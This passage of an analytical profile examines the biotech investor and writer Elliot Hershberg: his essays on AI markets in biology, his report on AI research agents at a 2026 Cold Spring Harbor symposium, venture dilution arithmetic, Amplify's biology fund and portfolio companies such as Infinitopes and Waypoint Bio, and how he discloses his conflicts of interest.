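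The first story is modeled on DNA sequencing. Twenty-five years ago, there was no market for high-throughput sequencing. The market is now worth about $10 billion a year, and its leading company, Illumina, makes 72% of its revenue from the consumables that each experiment uses up. Hershberg thinks computing could become a similar consumable. He notes that DeepMind's database of predicted protein structures has over two million users, and estimates that the world has 1.8 to 2.6 million biologists, so nearly all of them may already use AI. The user count is decent evidence of adoption, though it must include some students and casual visitors. It is much weaker evidence of a market, because the database is free.

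In the second story, prediction replaces some measurement. Amgen's scientists used to make a few hundred milligrams of a protein to find out how viscous it was. Now a model predicts viscosity from the protein's sequence, and the scientists don't make proteins that look unpromising. Amgen has 20 or 30 other models for properties that could cause trouble. Hershberg imagines a company selling such predictions to other companies and competing for the roughly $30 billion a year that he estimates drug makers pay contract research organizations.

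Whether that market grows or shrinks depends on demand. If $6 billion worth of laboratory experiments moved to computers at a tenth of the price, and researchers ran the same number, the market would be worth only $600 million. They would have to run ten times as many to bring it back to $6 billion. Hershberg bets that they would run at least that many. Scientists kept finding new uses for sequencing as its price fell, which supports his view.

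The third story is about Axiom, a startup whose models predict whether a drug will be toxic. Its co-founder Brandon White thinks a tool is worth more the closer it gets to the big decisions about a drug, especially late in development. Axiom has tested over 100,000 molecules on human liver cells and combined the results with clinical trial toxicity records for about 10,000 more. Hershberg writes that Axiom's models already outperform many of the laboratory tests in use, but he doesn't show the comparison. He discloses that Amplify led Axiom's first financing and that he invested some of his own savings.

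Hershberg leaves all six numbers blank, so he claims only that large businesses are possible. That would require large numbers. If X were $20 billion and Y were 10% in the first story, all the new startups together would take in $2 billion, less than half of Illumina's 2024 revenue.

The best objection in the comments at The Century of Biology is that laboratories find it hard to switch sequencing suppliers, but people move easily between AI models as prices and performance change. Large drug companies also generate the most data and can build their own models. Amgen is therefore awkward evidence for Hershberg, because it has strong demand for predictions but doesn't need to buy them. His own March essay also supports the objection by describing how quickly rivals matched AlphaFold 3. He acknowledges the risk of a "race to the bottom" on price. He suggests that better research, products that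 customers build into their routines, or access to computing power might prevent it, but he doesn't claim to know which.

Another reader noticed that Natera, which sells medical tests based on sequencing, had become worth more than Illumina, whose machines made such tests possible. The reader concluded that the biggest AI businesses might sell results rather than infrastructure. Axiom arguably already does this, because its customers pay for an answer about a particular drug.

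### AI agents at Cold Spring Harbor

By June 2026 Hershberg was writing about AI systems that could take over part of a scientist's job. His report in The Century of Biology covers the 90th Cold Spring Harbor Symposium, five days of talks on AI in biology at the laboratory where he had interviewed for graduate school. He wanted to show what had come after AlphaFold. Predicting a protein's structure suited AI unusually well because it had a clear question, a fixed answer and decades of data. Cells and tissues, by contrast, change constantly and operate on many scales at once.

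Some of the progress he describes is in efficiency. To find which of a microbe's 5,000 proteins interact, a conventional method has to check about 12.5 million pairs. Yunha Hwang of MIT presented a method that needs only about 5,000 calculations. Other speakers had used AI to make discoveries. Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna, which studies fertilization, used a relative of AlphaFold to predict how the known sperm proteins fit together in one complex. Hershberg overstates slightly when he compares the models to a digital microscope with a higher resolution than laboratory instruments. Pauli's experiments showed that fertilization needs all of the proteins and suggested that they work together, but didn't confirm the predicted shape.

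The talks on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got the strongest reaction. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind described AI Co-Scientist, in which a human sets a research goal and a group of agents proposes, criticizes and improves hypotheses in a kind of tournament. In its best-known test, it reached an explanation of how certain genes spread between bacteria in two days. The microbiologist José Penadés had spent ten years working out the same explanation and had not yet published it. Marinka Zitnik of Harvard presented agents that form their own teams and work on a problem for days. Le Cong of Stanford is developing a system that would let robots do the laboratory work too.

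A graduate student immediately asked Kohli what this meant for him and the undergraduates he taught. Kohli replied that scientists would always be valuable, but that their main skill would increasingly be asking the right questions. Hershberg describes the mood as a mixture of excitement, dismissiveness and anxiety, with younger researchers openly wondering about their careers. He shares the excitement but notes that scientists have dreamed of automated laboratories for decades and still do most of the work by hand. These worries about jobs are the closest he comes to discussing the risks of AI in the four essays. He does not discuss biosecurity or AI catastrophe in any of them.

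Two blogs picked up Hershberg's essay. One reposted the Co-Scientist passage under the title *AI in Biology*. In *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* (2026), a microbial ecologist who had mostly ignored AI until then traced Hershberg's account back to the paper by Penadés and his colleagues. The post adds that the researchers gave the same background to seven other AI systems of the time, and none of them came up with the key idea. The ecologist also thought that Co-Scientist's output looked more like research directions than hypotheses, and worried that students who rely on such systems might never develop the judgment to evaluate them. The posts show that the essay had attentive readers outside the biotech business, but two blogs are little evidence of its influence.

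A computational cancer biologist who attended the same symposium came away more troubled. *Reflections on Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's AI in Biology Symposium* (2026), which doesn't mention Hershberg, argues that the field is giving up understanding for prediction. One example is a neural network that researchers trained on millions of simulated planetary orbits. It forecast the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers used it to work out the force of gravity, they got a nonsensical law. A drug designer with a similar model of cancer might know that a tumour will become resistant without learning why, and so not know what to try next. The biologist concedes that patients may not care how a successful drug was found. Pauli's work suggests that prediction and understanding can be compatible, since the AI prediction gave her laboratory a specific mechanism to test.

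## Investing at Not Boring Capital and Amplify Partners

Hershberg started investing while he was still a doctoral student. 8VC's fellowship page lists him in its 2022 cohort, and in *The COB Vision* he gave his title there as Bio-IT Fellow. Neither page mentions a deal he worked on. By August he was also working with Not Boring Capital, Packy McCormick's venture fund. McCormick writes a business newsletter, also called Not Boring, and told its nearly 147,000 subscribers that Hershberg helped the fund find and back biology companies when he wasn't busy with his PhD. (The issue gives no year, but it mentions the "recent completion of the human genome", which fits 2022.)

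Hershberg called himself Not Boring Capital's Biotech Partner in May 2023. Only the unsigned networking profile also describes him as a research analyst there. SynBioBeta still listed him as Biotech Partner for a conference on 5–8 May 2025, but by 30 May he was writing on behalf of Amplify. On 5 June, Gage (2025) welcomed him as Amplify's newest partner in *Announcing $900M in new capital, our first digital biology fund* and said he would continue the newsletter. He probably moved that spring, unless the conference page was out of date.

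### Four forces and the dilution problem

McCormick's investors often asked him why a small fund would put money into biotech. Drug development is risky, and even a drug that works needs enormous amounts of capital. McCormick wrote that a small early investor seemed "bound to be diluted to smithereens" before anyone bought the company.

When a company raises money it issues new shares, which reduce every existing owner's percentage. If an investor starts with a share *s*, and the company sells a fraction *d* of itself in each of *n* later rounds, the investor ends up with

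$$s(1-d)^n$$

In a hypothetical example, a fund pays $500,000 for 5% of a drug startup, which then sells a 25% stake in each of four later rounds to pay for trials. The fund's share falls to 5% × 0.75⁴, or about 1.6%. If a drug company buys the startup for $400 million, the fund receives $6.3 million, nearly 13 times its money. But if the fund made ten such investments and the other nine failed, it would have spent $5 million to get back $6.3 million, a return of about 2.4% a year over ten years, before fees.

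Even that $400 million sale would have been unusual when the biotech investor Bruce Booth wrote about the problem, roughly a decade before Hershberg did. Booth counted only 17 acquisitions of venture-backed companies between 2007 and 2011 in which the buyer paid more than $400 million upfront. He considered a return of 5 to 15 times the investment a great success in biotech and thought returns of 100 times didn't happen.

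Hershberg replied in *Techbio Taxonomy*, a guest essay for McCormick. Techbio companies combine biology with software and run more like technology startups. He predicts they will be founder-led, deeply integrated, backed by new services, and massive.

"Founder-led" is a criticism of venture creation, in which an investment firm thinks up a company, finances it and hires experienced executives to run it. The firm takes most of the shares, and the scientists behind the idea may get a single-digit percentage or nothing. Hershberg also points out that each firm can build only a few companies at a time. He prefers the approach of Y Combinator, a startup programme that advises founders to sell only a small part of their company early.

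Hershberg calls a company "deeply integrated" when it combines several technologies in one product. Color Health, for example, combined DNA sequencing with software and process engineering, and cut the price of a test for inherited breast cancer risk from $4,000 to $250. "New services" are the biological version of the payment and database services that web startups rent. A young company can pay others to run its experiments or engineer its microbes, so it needs less capital. He uses "massive" to answer Booth, arguing that techbio companies can grow into lasting businesses worth billions instead of selling themselves to a drug company at the first chance.

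In the example, if cheaper services let the startup manage with two later rounds instead of four, the fund would keep 2.8% and receive about $11 million. It would receive $63 million if the startup needed all four rounds but sold for $4 billion. Hershberg's reply therefore depends mainly on very large outcomes, and his best examples of those aren't drug companies. Color, valued at $4.6 billion, sells tests, and Benchling, valued at $6 billion, sells software to laboratories. Neither had to take a drug through trials, and both valuations are based on what investors paid for a small part of the company, not on a sale of the whole. His most impressive figure for drug investing, a 397% annualized return at The Column Group between 2007 and 2015, comes from the specialist investors whose model he wants to replace.

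So he only partly answers McCormick's investors. A small fund can avoid much of the dilution by backing companies that sell tools and services, like the two holdings he names in the essay: Cromatic, the outsourcing startup, and Melonfrost, which was building an automated system for evolving new organisms. The objection still largely applies to startups that intend to develop their own drugs, and Hershberg himself writes that the cost of developing new drugs is rising exponentially.

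A reader at Not Boring asked for the missing evidence that biotech companies had become cheaper to build or quicker to succeed. The reader added that software companies grow cheaply because the internet gives them instant access to customers and another copy costs almost nothing, while biotech was still far from having either advantage. Friedman (2019), in *How Biotech Startup Funding Will Change in the Next 10 Years*, had already compared the two industries, writing for Y Combinator that raising money for a biotech company resembled raising money for a tech company ten years earlier.

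Amplify lists two drug discovery companies, Atomic AI and Unnatural Products, as investments from a prior firm. It doesn't name the firm, but it is most likely Not Boring Capital, since Hershberg was only a fellow at 8VC. Atomic AI uses a model similar to AlphaFold to develop RNA-based medicines. BioCentury's *Unnatural* (2025) describes how Unnatural Products uses robots to make large collections of ring-shaped peptides (short chains of amino acids). The company had raised a $32 million Series A, the larger round that usually follows a seed round, and had partnerships with Merck and BridgeBio, which Hershberg wrote about that same month. Amplify's list also includes "Digital Biology". This is presumably a company, since Gage includes it among his "notable past deals", though Amplify also uses the phrase for the whole field.

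### The Amplify Bio Manifesto

Amplify became known for backing software companies such as Datadog, and it invested in the drug discovery company Recursion in 2016. In 2025 it raised $900 million, including $200 million for its first fund dedicated to biology. Hershberg introduced that fund in the manifesto of 30 May.

Hershberg compares biology with software at the start of cloud computing. Once Amazon began renting out servers, web startups no longer had to buy their own. A few engineers could launch a product with very little money, and many more people started companies. He expects the same in biology, where founders can now rent laboratory benches and computing power. He claims they can make "unprecedented progress on a seed budget". Amplify wants to back them "from day one", before their success is obvious to other investors.

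The main difficulty is the cost of developing a drug, which the manifesto puts at an average of $2.23 billion in 2024. According to the manifesto, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has also halved every decade since 1950. Drug development can stay expensive even when rented benches make the first experiments cheaper, because they do little to reduce the cost of trials in patients. Unlike a web startup, which can start selling as soon as its product works, a drug company at that point still has years of testing ahead.

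Two recent financings suggest that a seed round can pay for discovery and perhaps a first small trial, but not for showing that a drug works. According to Cambridge Enterprise's *£65m Series A to advance amyloidosis therapy*, the startup Immutrin raised $87 million to take one antibody through clinical proof of concept, the first good evidence that a drug works in patients. Wu (2026), in *BrainChild hauls in $116M to make cell therapies for childhood brain cancers*, reports that BrainChild, whose treatment had reached mid-stage testing, raised $116 million. These are only two companies, and the size of a round depends on investors' enthusiasm as well as on costs.

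The cloud comparison suits companies that sell software and data much better. Of the seven companies on Amplify Partners' *Amplify Bio* page, at least five, including Axiom and Chai, build computational models, so they can sell a product without running a clinical trial. The wider portfolio has more than 20 biology companies, according to Amplify's 2026 job advertisement, *Bio Platform Lead*. Two of the companies named in the advertisement, Infinitopes and Waypoint Bio, are developing their own treatments, which makes them a harder test of the manifesto.

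### Infinitopes

Infinitopes wants to stop cancer from coming back after surgery. Its first vaccine, ITOP1, is for cancer of the oesophagus. Many companies predict a tumour's antigens, the molecular markers that a vaccine targets, from its DNA or RNA. Infinitopes instead measures which protein fragments the tumour cells in patients' tissue display on their surface, then uses AI models to pick out the useful ones. It looks for antigens that many patients share, so it can make one vaccine in bulk. A harmless virus carries the antigens into the body. Hershberg writes that such vaccines can be made for as little as $3–4 a dose and stored in an ordinary refrigerator.

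He gives several reasons for investing, including the method for finding targets, the choice of a virus that strongly stimulates T cells (the immune cells that kill tumour cells), and the timing of the trial. He also thinks the field's prospects have improved. In Moderna's melanoma trial, a personalized vaccine had lowered the risk of recurrence by 49% after five years. This result is encouraging for cancer vaccines in general but is weaker support for Infinitopes' vaccine, because Moderna makes a separate mRNA vaccine for each patient, while Infinitopes gives everyone the same viral vaccine, for a different cancer. *'A monumental leap forward'* (Steenhuysen, 2026), an August news report on a cancer vaccine breakthrough, also covered the personalized approach.

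Amplify and Octopus Ventures led a $15.4 million investment in Infinitopes, bringing its seed round to $35.1 million, as Infinitopes (2026) announced on 21 January. The company had planned to start its trial in the first half of 2025, according to Cancer Research Horizons' *Infinitopes granted Phase 1/2a clinical trial application approval* (2025), and it had the regulator's permission by 9 April that year. But it didn't announce its first vaccinated patient until 23 July 2026, about five years after its founding. When the new money arrived, co-founder Jonathan Kwok said it "unlocks" the trial. If he meant that literally, the first $19.7 million of seed money wasn't enough to begin testing in patients, even with public grants.

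In March 2026 Hershberg wrote that the trial was "already enrolling", and its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *A clinical trial assessing the safety, tolerability and anti-tumour activity* (2025), also listed it as recruiting in April. Patients have chemotherapy before their first dose, so this is consistent with the July announcement. They receive one dose before surgery and another after it. The idea is that the immune system may learn to recognize more of the cancer while the tumour is still there.

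The University of Oxford is running the trial with Infinitopes. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *First patient dosed in oesophageal cancer vaccine trial* (2026) describes a plan to test safety in eight patients, then compare the vaccine with placebo in 52 more. Cancer Research Horizons' *Infinitopes doses first patient with precision off-the-shelf therapeutic cancer vaccine ITOP1* (2026) gives the same numbers, with the first safety and immune data expected from early 2027. Eight patients are too few to show whether the vaccine prevents recurrence, and results from 52 may give only a hint.

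Infinitopes is also an awkward example of a founder-led company. Kwok was chief executive in January 2026, but by March he was president and chief medical officer, and Dan Menichella, a former chief executive of the vaccine company CureVac, had replaced him. Hershberg praises the combination of first-time founders and experienced leaders. The combination is sensible for a company entering trials, but it is close to what he criticized in 2022, when he complained that investors brought in executives to run scientists' companies. One difference is that a founder still has a senior role at Infinitopes.

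### Waypoint Bio

Waypoint works on CAR T therapy, which gives a patient's T cells a synthetic receptor so that they find and kill cancer cells. The therapy has worked remarkably well against blood cancers but much less well against solid tumours, where the cells have to get into the tissue and survive there. Doctors usually remove the T cells, engineer them in a laboratory and return them. Waypoint is developing an "in vivo" version, in which a virus delivers the receptor's gene to T cells inside the body.

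Waypoint tests thousands of receptor designs at once in animals. It takes detailed images of the tissue so its scientists can see which cells entered the tumour and what happened around them, whereas most tests of this kind produce a table of gene activity. An AI model then uses the results, patient samples and published papers to suggest new designs.

In *Waypoint Bio*, Hershberg (2026) compares this to software debugging tools, a business Amplify knows well. He invested mainly because he thinks biologists understand the mechanisms of some diseases well enough for treatment to be an engineering problem. In the company's announcement, he added that AI makes ideas plentiful, so the scarce resource is an experiment that can distinguish good designs from bad ones. This fits the argument in *On Modality Commoditization* that value moves away from whatever becomes easy to make.

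Amplify led Waypoint Bio's $20 million Series A in May 2026, and Hershberg joined the board. The company says that WAY-103, its lead treatment for stomach and pancreatic tumours, was more than 15 times as potent in animals as treatments already in clinical testing and did less harm to healthy tissue, but its announcement doesn't include the data. Success in animals is also a poor guide in this field, because it has been hard to repeat in people with solid tumours.

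Waypoint planned to begin its first trial, an investigator-led study in China, in late 2026 and to use the same funding to prepare a second treatment, for colorectal cancer. The financing appears to be the company's latest news. If $20 million gets WAY-103 into patients, that will be decent support for Hershberg's claim about what founders can do with little money. But much of the saving would come from running a small trial of this kind in China, which has little to do with cloud computing or rented lab benches.

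When Amplify invested, Waypoint already had a lead drug and animal results, and Infinitopes had regulatory permission for its trial, so neither is an example of Amplify investing "from day one". The two companies share an adviser, Kristen Hege, a former head of early cell therapy trials at Bristol Myers Squibb. She joined Waypoint's scientific board first, and Infinitopes (2026) announced on 28 July that she had joined its own.

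### Advisers and the company story

Amplify offers founders help with hiring and with finding their first customers. In April 2026, Hershberg and Dhaliwal added four people with experience in biology:

- **Hani Goodarzi**, a computational biologist at the Arc Institute and a co-founder of Tahoe, joined as a venture partner.
- **Michael Fischbach**, Hershberg's former doctoral adviser, has co-founded several companies, including Revolution Medicines. He also teaches a Stanford course on how to choose a research problem.
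- **Steve Holtzman** was the chief business officer of Millennium Pharmaceuticals, where the company's partnerships brought in more than $2 billion in committed funding.
- **Patrick Loerch** runs clinical data science at the drug company Gilead and sits on the committees that oversee its research portfolio.

Loerch may be the most useful of the four to a founder who has only worked in a university, because he knows how a large drug company decides what to pursue.

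Hershberg reads the research closely to help founders find "platform-disease fit", meaning a disease that suits their technology. He also helps them write their company's story, which he considers essential for strategy, fundraising and hiring. He likes to quote the investor Ben Horowitz, who said that "the story is the strategy". He had described the work at Not Boring similarly, as backing scientific founders and helping them tell their stories.

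### Writing about his own investments

That makes it hard to separate his writing from his investing. A good essay about a company can bring it customers, employees and further investment, which make his fund's stake more valuable. It also shows other founders what he could do for them.

| Company | Where he wrote about it | His interest | What he disclosed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cromatic | *Techbio Taxonomy*, 2022 | Not Boring holding; sponsor of the essay | Both, in separate places |
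| Melonfrost | *Techbio Taxonomy*, 2022 | Not Boring holding | The investment |
| Atomic AI | *Techbio Taxonomy*, 2022 | Investment before he joined Amplify, date unclear | No stake |
| Tahoe | *What Are Virtual Cells?*, 2025 | Amplify holding | The investment |
| Axiom | *On AI Infrastructure in Biology*, 2025 | Amplify holding; his own savings | Both |
| Infinitopes | Amplify's site, 2026 | Amplify holding | The investment, and Kwok's notes on a draft |
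| Waypoint Bio | Amplify's site, 2026 | Amplify holding; his board seat | The investment |

His record on disclosure is good, with two possible gaps. He praised Atomic AI without mentioning a stake, but he may not have had one yet. The Waypoint post leaves out his board seat, although the company announced it publicly.

Cromatic is the most uncomfortable case. Its advertisement, which also ran in The Century of Biology's *Techbio Taxonomy*, opens with the claim that launching a biotech startup now takes less capital. This is also a main claim of the essay beneath it, and the one for which the reader at Not Boring wanted figures. So a company that profits from the idea sponsored an essay promoting it, and Hershberg, who wrote the essay, worked for a fund that owned part of the company. He disclosed both relationships but left readers to connect them.

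Some ties came later. Hershberg discussed Chai Discovery in March 2025, and within three months he had joined a firm with a stake in it. His archive includes a September 2025 essay on Manifold Bio, whose executive chair is Holtzman. Amplify doesn't name Manifold among its investments, and it announced Holtzman's role just over six months after the essay. These ties show how small the field is, and there is nothing improper in them. Goodarzi, who has defended virtual cell models in the press, co-founded a company that supplies data for them and now works with the fund that invested in it.

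Disclosure helps readers know when to be careful, but it doesn't replace the evidence a more sceptical writer would have asked for. Hershberg, for example, disclosed his investment in Axiom but gave no data to support his praise of its models. To his credit, his virtual cell essay gave plenty of room to the evidence against virtual cell models, even though Amplify had invested in Tahoe, which would benefit if the models succeeded.
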